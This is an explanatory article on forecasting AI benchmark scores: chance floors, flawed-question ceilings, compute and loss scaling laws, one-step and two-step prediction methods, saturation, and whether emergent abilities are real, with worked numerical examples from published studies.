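# How AI benchmark scores scale with compute, time and other capabilities

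## Benchmarks, compute and the curves that connect them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmark scores tend to rise in regular ways over time, as developers use more computation on a model, and as models get better at other tests. Researchers fit curves to these relationships and extend them to estimate what a future model will score or when some model will reach a given score. How far these estimates can be trusted depends partly on what the scores measure.

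### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* is the hardest part of a 338-problem mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. The model must submit a short program that returns the answer. The problems aren't multiple choice, so random guessing scores about zero.

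On a multiple-choice test, guessing pays. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and random guessing gets 25% on average. That is the test's floor. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, as it stood in September 2026, the weakest of 138 models has 27% and the strongest 95.45%. For people, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% for PhD experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Researchers often take the floor out before they compare such numbers. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, use

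corrected score = (score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

which turns the experts' 65% into 53% and the non-experts' 34% into a mere 12%.

A score also has sampling error, because a test has a limited number of questions. With a true success rate s and n questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). For 198 questions, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points at a 50% success rate and 1.5 at 95%.

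The ceiling is the highest score a model can earn by answering correctly. It is nominally 100%, but many benchmarks contain faulty questions, which the Stanford AI Lab sorts into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults. A model that solves such a question correctly can still lose the point. For example, one automatic grader gave zero for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal.

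Faults like these are common in hard tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. It accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left the other 689 unresolved. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version.

The largest corrections come from physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six benchmarks. Removing the questions they found flawed raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 47.3% to 78.7%. That increase probably overstates the effect, because the reviewers checked only questions the model had failed in every attempt, so flawed questions that it happened to pass stayed in. The result on CMT-Benchmark,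 a set of 50 condensed-matter problems, is more reliable. They repaired 29 problems, dropped one and kept the same grader, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real software problems, but flawed tasks limit the score a model can legitimately reach. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, mostly tests that fail correct fixes. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which puts the ceiling near 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. A model could still score above this ceiling, however. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the material in training.

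Whether errors in a benchmark change the ranking of models seems to depend on how close the models' scores are. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor flagged 125 questions on a medical test. Removing them raised every model's score by two to three points and left the order of the twelve models unchanged, except for one broken tie. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems where top models have similar scores, corrections moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place, according to the Stanford AI Lab. For anyone fitting a curve, the highest achievable score matters more than the ranking, because a trend that flattens at 84% looks like a slowdown in AI if the analyst assumes that models could have reached 100%.

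### Compute and loss

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A language model consists of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the usual shortcut. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs twice as much as the forward one. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

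training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 55 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP to train. Tokens count again each time they are repeated in training, and in a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for a given token count. Developers often don't disclose these figures, so many published values are estimates. Epoch AI allows a factor of 3 either way for the entries it is most confident in and a factor of 31 for its speculative ones.

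Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. Inference needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A 10,000-token answer from the same 55-billion-parameter model takes around 10^15 FLOP, roughly a billionth of the model's training compute.

Loss is a model's average error at predicting the next token of text, and lower is better. If the model gave the true next token probability p, its error on that token is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Loss never reaches zero because text can't be fully predicted. It falls smoothly as training compute grows, following formulas given in the next section, and benchmark accuracy rises as loss falls. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes accuracy rising from chance level in weak models with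 high loss to near the maximum in strong models with low loss.

Graphs of these relations almost always put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. One reason is that compute varies so widely. The smallest training runs in the curve fits of Krajewski and colleagues used 3 × 10^18 FLOP, while one count by Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models at 10^25 FLOP or more. If an ordinary axis placed 10^25 ten centimeters from the origin, 10^22 would be only a tenth of a millimeter from it. The other reason is that performance responds to proportional increases in compute. Going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP can change a model a great deal, but adding the same amount to a 10^25 run increases its compute by less than 1% and makes little difference.

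### Power laws, exponentials and logistic curves

A power law has the form y = A × x^(−α), so multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by the same amount. If x is compute and α = 0.1, every tenfold increase in compute cuts y by about 21%. The part of the loss that training can remove roughly follows a power law, so it plots as a roughly straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

An exponential has the form y = a × b^t, so equal additions to t, such as one more year, multiply y by a fixed factor. For example, Epoch AI finds that training compute grows about 4.2 times a year, doubling about every six months. An exponential plots as a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

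Accuracy has a ceiling, so neither shape can describe it for long. A logistic curve starts flat, rises steeply and then levels off. It is based on the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at z = 0. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits such a curve to pass rates against the logarithm of compute, with separate parameters for its ceiling, steepness and midpoint.

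*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains why benchmark scores follow an S-curve as capability increases. A model scores near the bottom on a test that is too hard for it and near the top on one that is too easy. In between, its score rises roughly in line with capability. The curve is steeper when the tasks are closer in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes models from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything.

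This formula describes the data well, but other formulas also produce S-shaped curves. Krajewski and colleagues get one by modeling the negative logarithm of accuracy as a power law in compute. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared several S-curves as models of how scores rise with the time a model spends on a task, and a logistic in log time fitted best.

### A four-choice test, worked through

Take an invented test with four options per question, and suppose that scores follow

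score = 25% + 75% × σ(1.5 × (log10 C − 24))

where C is training compute in FLOP. The 25% is the floor, the 75% is the distance from floor to ceiling, 1.5 sets the steepness, and the midpoint lies at 10^24 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 25.8% | – |
| 10^22 | 28.6% | 2.7 points |
| 10^23 | 38.7% | 10.1 points |
| 10^24 | 62.5% | 23.8 points |
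| 10^25 | 86.3% | 23.8 points |
| 10^26 | 96.4% | 10.1 points |

Every row multiplies compute by ten, but the gains range from under 3 points to almost 24. On the same curve, a developer who went from 10^21 to 10^22 might conclude that scale does nothing for this test, while one who went from 10^23 to 10^24 might expect a perfect score from the next two steps. The compute needed per point changes even faster than the gains do. The step from 10^25 to 10^26 adds ten times as much compute as the step before it but raises the score by less than half as much, so each point takes over twenty times as much compute.

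Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio between the part of the score above the floor and the part still missing below the ceiling by the same factor, e^1.5 or about 4.5. The curve bends only because the percentage score has to stay between the floor and the ceiling.

In the same example, an error of up to a factor of 3 in C, in either direction, means the predicted score near the midpoint could be anywhere from about 50% to 75%. When a real model's score is far from a fitted curve, an inaccurate compute estimate may be the reason.

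### Three quantities for the horizontal axis

A curve with training compute on the horizontal axis lets a developer estimate what a run of a given size will score if the training recipe stays the same.

Scores can instead be plotted against calendar time to predict when the best available model will reach a given score. The date is a proxy for the things that change over the years, including larger training runs, better methods and better data. If compute were the only thing that changed in the four-choice example, and it grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, a tenfold increase would take 1.6 years and the climb from 35% to 90% would take about four years. When compute grows by a constant factor, each year is an equal step along the logarithmic compute axis, so an S-curve in log compute is also an S-curve in time.

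A curve can also relate benchmark scores to other capabilities, so that a model's results on other tests can be used to predict its score on this one. This approach works even when the developer has disclosed nothing about compute, and it is the idea behind combined indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale. However, this approach doesn't show when models will reach a given score or how much compute they will need.

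### Reading between the points and beyond them

Interpolation means reading a fitted curve between measured points. Extrapolation means reading it past the last one, and it is a much riskier business, because curves that agree on all the data so far can part ways afterwards. Suppose that researchers have tested models only up to 10^23 FLOP on the four-choice test. The curve above fits their data. So does this one, whose ceiling is 80%:

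score = 25% + 55% × σ(1.57 × (log10 C − 23.71))

From 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP, the two curves differ by at most about a tenth of a point, far less than the sampling error of any ordinary test. They are 13 points apart at 10^25 (86% against 74%) and 18 points apart at 10^26. More models below 10^23 would hardly help tell them apart, because the ceiling shows up in the data only once scores have started to level off.

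Short extrapolations are safer. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. Their predictions missed by an average of 2 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from half a point on one science test to 5.6 points on GSM8K. That is a good result, but the extrapolation was only about a quarter as long, on a logarithmic scale, as the range they had already measured.

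### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when frontier models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them. Frontier models are those that had the highest score when they were released. Models can outperform people before a benchmark saturates. GPQA Diamond, for example, still distinguished between models long after the best of them had passed the experts' score of 65%.

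Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure how hard it is to distinguish a benchmark's top models by their scores. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, call the result R, and compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores converge. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 have a value of 0.7 or higher, which they label high or very high saturation. Some of these may reflect what they call stagnation, where the top models score similarly but well below the maximum, and a better model could still pull ahead.

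The count of 29 depends on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in it with the square root of that number, to keep huge benchmarks from dominating. On the Vals AI leaderboard, the top five GPQA Diamond scores run from 95.45% down to 93.94%. Their index for this test is 0.97 with the square root, but using the full 198 questions lowers it to 0.64, which is below the threshold. Across all 60 benchmarks, this choice barely changes the order, but only 18% of them stay in the same band out of five. The finding about causes looks more reliable. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tend to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

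Testers lose interest in saturated benchmarks and stop running them or reporting scores, so the record ends early. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models, and OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Early data is thin too, because older models score near zero on tests that are hard enough for current ones. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023 and 1% on a mock version of AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath's easier tiers, before the corrections. None of these three tests covers the whole two and a half years well.

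Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. To get a longer trend, forecasters have to put many benchmarks on one scale, as the combined indices do, or measure tasks by how long they take people, as time horizons do.

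## From training compute to benchmark scores

Before paying for a large training run, a developer can train a series of small models to estimate the large model's benchmark score. The two-step method uses the small models to predict the large model's loss, then converts that loss into a score. The one-step method fits the score directly to training compute.

### Predicting the loss

The usual formula for loss comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on a language model called Chinchilla:

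L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other five values to their small runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The term with N is the extra loss from a finite model, the term with D is the extra loss from finite data, and both shrink as power laws.

For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, arrived at

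L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

L is a task loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text of the correct answers, in bits per byte. Doubling the parameters cuts the middle term by about 15%. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, L is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.75.

The same compute could also train a model with 37 billion parameters on 740 billion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, and the formula predicts a loss of 0.73. Developers often choose the smaller model anyway because it is cheaper to run, which is called over-training. A formula that contains only total compute gives the same prediction for both models.

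Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, checked whether the loss formula survives over-training. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections, using between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. If the exponents a and b are equal, the formula can be rewritten in terms of compute C and tokens per parameter M:

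L = E + (p × M^h + q × M^(−h)) × C^(−h)

Here h is half of a, and p and q are fitted constants. Over-training changes the factor in brackets but not the exponent on C, so on logarithmic axes the removable part of the loss falls along parallel lines, one for each value of M. The data showed this pattern, and from five small runs Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a heavily over-trained model to within 0.7%, although that model used 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined.

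Loss forecasts have held up at larger scale too. Marin, a team that builds open models, registered a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series (25 billion parameters, 10^23 FLOP) before training it. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and needed 300 times less compute than the training run. The error bars on such forecasts are less reliable than the forecasts. In a simulation for *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals contained only 61% of the losses beyond the fitted range.

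### From loss to a score

Soon after GPT-3 came out, Finnveden (2020) plotted its benchmark scores against loss rather than model size in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, correcting the scores for guessing. OpenAI had published results for eight models of different sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens. That was far more data than the small models could use efficiently, so model size was a poor guide to what a well-planned training run could achieve.

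Scores in most of the 11 task categories rose in nearly straight lines as the logarithm of loss fell, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose sharply. Finnveden had too little data to tell where the straight lines would bend, so he extended the trends both as lines and as S-curves. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and thought the S-curves were more likely to be too low than too high.

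Meta's 2024 forecast for Llama 3 also used loss as an intermediate step. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta's researchers related training compute to the loss on correct answers, then used an S-curve to convert that loss into accuracy. They did this for one benchmark, a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge.

Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over 17 tasks. They kept only tasks on which a model with 154 million parameters could already beat chance by 10 points. The average error rate fitted the formula

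error rate = r − k × e^(−g × L)

with r, k and g fitted to six runs. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took 20 times as much compute as those six combined, the prediction was off by 0.05% of the actual error rate, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Some of that accuracy was luck, since the same procedure missed by 0.14% and 2.9% on the other two text collections, and by 3.6% for the heavily over-trained model. It also depended on the largest of the six runs. When Gadre and colleagues left that run out of the accuracy fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. The run accounts for about nine-tenths of the fitting compute, so without it they were extrapolating more than 200-fold instead of 20-fold. Errors were much larger on individual tasks than on the average, reaching 82% on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending to a short passage.

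Bhagia and colleagues went after individual tasks. Their "ladder" consists of 16 models: four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of data. The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model that took about 30 times as much and a 13-billion-parameter model that took 75 times as much. For MMLU, the accuracy curve was

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 × σ(4.83 × (L − 0.62))

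which turns the loss of 0.75 from the example above into about 52%. The smaller target really scored about 49%, and the original fit missed it by just 0.6 points. Most of the difference is probably rounding in the published constants. If the exponent on N were 0.225 instead of 0.23, the predicted loss would go up by 0.025.

Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. They were within about 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (physical reasoning) and Social IQa (social reasoning), but 10 to 11 points too low on ARC-Challenge. When the ladder used only 0.1% of the smaller target's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

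These scores differ somewhat from the ones developers advertise. Bhagia and colleagues counted a model as choosing whichever answer text had the lowest loss, because models this small guess at random when they have to name a letter. To predict MMLU accuracy in the letter format, they had to fit the curve to checkpoints from the target model's own training, up to the halfway point for the 7-billion-parameter model. The prediction was then within half a point, but a developer who has trained a model that far has already spent much of the training budget.

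### An error through both steps

The steeper the accuracy curve, the more an error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score. Suppose accuracy rises 1.5 points for every 0.01 drop in loss at the steepest part of the curve. If the predicted loss is 0.02 too high there, the predicted score is 3 points too low. Near the ceiling, where the curve is almost flat, the same error would barely change the predicted score.

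Real benchmarks differ a lot in how much an error in predicted loss can change the predicted score. The steepest slope of an S-curve is its height times its steepness, divided by 4. With the constants of Bhagia and colleagues, this is 0.9 points per 0.01 of loss for MMLU and 2.3 for HellaSwag, so a loss error of 0.02 could shift the predicted score by up to 1.8 points on MMLU and 4.6 on HellaSwag. HellaSwag was still easy to predict because the loss forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model was off by only 0.3%.

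Converting loss to accuracy adds its own error. On ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 85%, and the forecast was 8 points too low. The curve used for the conversion would have missed by almost 4 points even with the true loss, and the rest of the error came from a loss forecast that was 13% too high. On Social IQa, the curve alone missed by 4.7% of the score, but the two errors partly canceled, so the full forecast missed by only 2.0%.

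A poor choice of loss can make the problem much worse. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account, and on PIQA its whole useful range was only 0.04. Accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, at a loss of 0.69 to 83% at 0.65, or about 8 points per 0.01. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a 0.6% error in the predicted loss led to a 2.9% error in the predicted score.

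### Fitting scores directly to compute

OpenAI had already used the one-step route for GPT-4. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, the company measured how often smaller models solved the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, took the logarithm of the pass rates, and fitted a power law in compute to the average. The smaller runs used up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The average followed a smooth trend even though larger models did worse on some individual problems.

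Krajewski and colleagues' own law is very similar:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the score after correction for guessing, and A and α are the only constants to fit for each benchmark. If α = 0.2 and a model scores 10%, each tenfold increase in compute divides −ln Q by about 1.6, so the score rises to 23%, then 40%, 56%, 69% and 79%. The curve is steepest at a score of 37% and levels off slowly, unlike a logistic curve, which is symmetrical around its midpoint. The formula has no counterpart to E, so the predicted score approaches 100% with enough compute. This is wrong for a benchmark with faulty questions, and Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling.

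The researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. The twelve benchmarks include science questions, trivia, grade-school math and programming. A second version of the law replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, which lets it handle over-trained models. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit.

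Krajewski and colleagues argue that the two-step route is worse because converting loss to accuracy amplifies errors in the loss. On their own models, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average (2 in their main test), while the two-step versions were off by 4.4 points with a straight line from loss to accuracy and 4.7 with a logistic curve. They also report that the two-step curves often fit the small runs better but predicted the large ones worse, which would be a clear sign of compounding errors.

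Their averages don't support that last claim. The typical error on the small runs was 1.1 points for the direct law, and 2.3 and 1.7 points for the two-step versions. The two-step curves already fit these known data worse, so at least some of the gap in prediction may come from poor fits rather than from errors accumulating between the steps.

The distance covered matters as well. This table compares how far each study went beyond the largest run in its fit.

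| Study and route | Largest run in the fit (FLOP) | Largest target (FLOP) | Increase | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues, two-step | 2.4 × 10^20 | 5.7 × 10^21 | 24-fold | 0.05% to 2.9% of the 17-task error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues, two-step | 2 × 10^21 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 200-fold | 4.2 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, two-step | 6 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^22 | 6.7-fold | 4.4 to 4.7 points |
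| Krajewski and colleagues, one-step | 6 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^22 | 6.7-fold | 1.5 to 2 points |

Bhagia and colleagues' two-step forecasts had slightly smaller errors over a 200-fold increase than those of Krajewski and colleagues had over a 6.7-fold increase. The benchmarks only partly overlap, so the comparison isn't strict, but it suggests that the two-step method can do better than it did in the Apple experiments. One reason may be the amount of data used to fit the accuracy curve. Bhagia and colleagues used about 1,400 checkpoints saved during training, and they added an artificial point at zero loss and 100% accuracy to constrain the curve.

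They also tried a one-step fit, but its average errors were more than 30 points. They had only 16 finished models from which to estimate the formula's seven constants, and for one benchmark the fitted curve didn't depend on model size at all. Krajewski and colleagues' law has two constants and was fitted to many more runs. The number of constants relative to the data seems to matter more than whether the fit has one step or two.

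The direct law is the simpler choice, and probably the better one, when the small models already score well above chance and the target model isn't much bigger. Both routes require choosing the shape of the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this by training a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's predictions were off by 2.0 points on average across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for logistic scaling laws.

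### When the small models score near zero

A direct fit has no usable data if all the small models score near chance. Krajewski and colleagues drop any run that scores less than 5 points above chance. They could still fit GSM8K, a grade-school math test, because a tenth of their training data was math problems. When they trained on general web text alone, their models stayed at chance on math and code.

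Without that early signal, forecasts can be too low. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the Delphi models on GSM8K. Every model below 10^22 FLOP got 2% or less, while the one at 10^23 got 25.9%. A standard one-step fit to the models up to 10^20 FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low for the 10^23 model. Adding the models up to 10^22 only reduced the error to 12 points.

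Their remedy is to make the test easier by adjustable amounts. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each token it writes. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help, H, even for models that score almost nothing unaided. More help has much the same effect as more compute, so a single curve can cover both:

score = σ(b1 × log10 C + b2 × H + b3)

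The full version also has a fitted floor and ceiling. The researchers fit it to small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will score on its own. When the help came from a stronger model, they predicted the score at 10^23 FLOP to within 3 points, using only Delphi models up to 10^20 FLOP. That is a 1,000-fold extrapolation, far larger than any in the table above.

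The method needs a correct worked solution for every problem, and the version that produced this result also needs a stronger model that splits text into the same tokens. The method was less precise on finished models from other developers, which come in only five or six sizes per family. Across the families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard fit.

Marin's two-step forecasts for Delphi use the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which improves steadily even while accuracy stays at chance level. Marin couldn't use the small Delphi models to determine how that probability translates into accuracy, so it used other developers' models for that step.

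### What a developer knows that an outsider doesn't

A developer can train small models with the same architecture, data mixture and training method as a planned large model, and it knows N and D exactly. This lets it predict the large model's score before training it. An outsider sees finished models that differ in all these respects. If two of them score differently at the same estimated compute, the cause might be better data, more over-training or an error in the compute estimate.

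A developer can also repeat its training runs, which nobody outside the company can do for a commercial model. Two runs with identical settings produce somewhat different models because each starts from different random numbers. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of the small Delphi models and averaged the results, which cut the mean error of their GSM8K forecasts from 10.2 points to 3.3.

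Models with similar loss can have quite different abilities, so knowing the loss of other developers' models wouldn't solve the outsider's problem either. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text. The ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 (1 would be perfect agreement) with the models' actual order on six hard benchmarks.

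The 0.81 figure comes from measuring how well each model predicts solutions written by a stronger model, using features such as how often the model's top guess matches the next token in the solution. Outsiders can do this with any model whose weights are public, but not with one that only returns text. Within a single training run, similar measures roughly halved the error in forecasting accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute.

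The developer's advantage is clearest for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. All the two-step forecasts above, and the direct ones by Krajewski and colleagues, are for models that have only been through that stage. Developers then train their models to follow instructions and reason, which can change benchmark scores considerably. The published tests also stop well short of the largest models. Bhagia and colleagues tried their ladder on a 32-billion-parameter model that took 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its predictions were within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa but less accurate on the noisier tasks. Dozens of models have since used at least nine times as much compute.

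An outsider can realistically aim to predict a range of scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) pools results from many developers' models to estimate what score a model pretrained with a given amount of compute can reach after further training.

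## Why single tasks are harder to predict than averages

A backtest checks a forecasting method against results that are already known. David Owen ran an early one for Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), covering 36 model sizes from 11 model families. He fitted S-curves to the scores of the smaller models and used them to predict the scores of the larger ones. The tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200. When extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the more difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

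Most tasks did better than that average suggests. Over half had errors below 10%, but a minority had much larger ones, particularly multiple-choice tasks.

### What averaging removes and what it hides

If a forecast is too high on some tasks and too low on others, the errors partly cancel in the average. With n tasks and independent errors, the error of the average shrinks by a factor of √n. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks, so an error of 18 points per task would shrink to about 4. The actual error was 6. This comparison is rough because the 18-point figure also includes other tasks, but it suggests that some of the errors had a common cause. For example, a model trained on unusually good data may beat its forecast on nearly every task, and averaging can't remove that error.

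Averaging also smooths out jumps. Suppose 20 tasks each go from 0% to 100% at a different amount of compute. Each jump raises the average by only 5 points, so the average climbs steadily. A forecaster could correctly predict that the average will rise from 50% to 60% without knowing which two tasks the next model will master. That is a problem for anyone who wants to predict one particular ability, such as finding security flaws in software.

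A decline on one task is just as easy to miss in the average. If one of the 20 tasks drops from 60% to 40%, the average falls by one percentage point, and gains of just over one point on each of the other tasks offset that.

The choice of tasks also affects how predictable an average is. Gadre and colleagues accurately predicted a 17-task average, but they included only tasks on which a small model already beat chance. This excluded tasks whose scores stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply.

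### Sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Scores stay near chance up to some amount of compute and then rise well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict the rise.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of tasks on which models did poorly until they reached a certain scale. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of two- and three-digit arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. LaMDA, a Google model family, needed 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP scored clearly above chance.

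A score that stays flat as models grow can still rise at a larger scale. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later scored above chance without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

Some jumps look sharper than they are because there were few models to plot. If a model family has only four sizes, a steep but smooth rise can fall entirely between two of them. In the 2023 backtest, Epoch AI found that tasks that had seemed unpredictable in small samples became partly predictable with more data points. Wei and colleagues warned that the thresholds aren't fixed, since better training data can produce the same ability with less compute.

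### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and it earns a point only if every step is right. If the steps are independent,

score = p^L

For a ten-step answer, this gives:

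| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 of 10 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 of 10 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 of 10 | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 accuracy per step has learned a lot, but its score rises by only about 11 points. Improving from 0.80 to 0.99 adds about 80 points. Early progress is even harder to see on a small test. At 0.60 accuracy per step, a model's true score is 0.6%, so it has a better than even chance of getting none of 100 questions right.

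If −ln p falls as a power law in compute, the formula makes −ln(score) L times that power law. This matches the direct law of Krajewski and colleagues, −ln Q = A/C^α, with L included in A. A longer answer therefore has a larger A, which moves the scaling curve to the right on a logarithmic compute axis but doesn't make it steeper. With α = 0.2, a ten-step task needs 100,000 times as much compute as a one-step task to reach the same score. The score on the one-step task may therefore be rising steadily while the score on the ten-step task is still near zero.

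Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scores jumped as the models got larger when only exact answers counted, but the same outputs showed smooth improvement when the researchers counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above zero on exact answers.

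"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92% of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This would be weaker evidence that the scoring rules cause the jumps if most of the tasks used those rules anyway. LaMDA provides more direct evidence. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

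Whether partial credit makes sense depends on how the answer will be used. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Someone who needs complete answers will see a sudden jump in performance even if the model's accuracy on each step improved smoothly.

Smooth improvement in per-step accuracy can help forecast the score on a multi-step task, but small errors in the per-step forecast compound with each step. If the predicted accuracy per step is 90% and the true value is between 88% and 92%, the score on a ten-step task could be from 28% to 43%.

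### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still flat. But they thought scoring was only a partial explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where an answer has no chain of steps to get right. They also couldn't tell from the loss at what scale a jump would come. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim to explain every case either, and they couldn't test several of the models concerned because those weren't publicly available.

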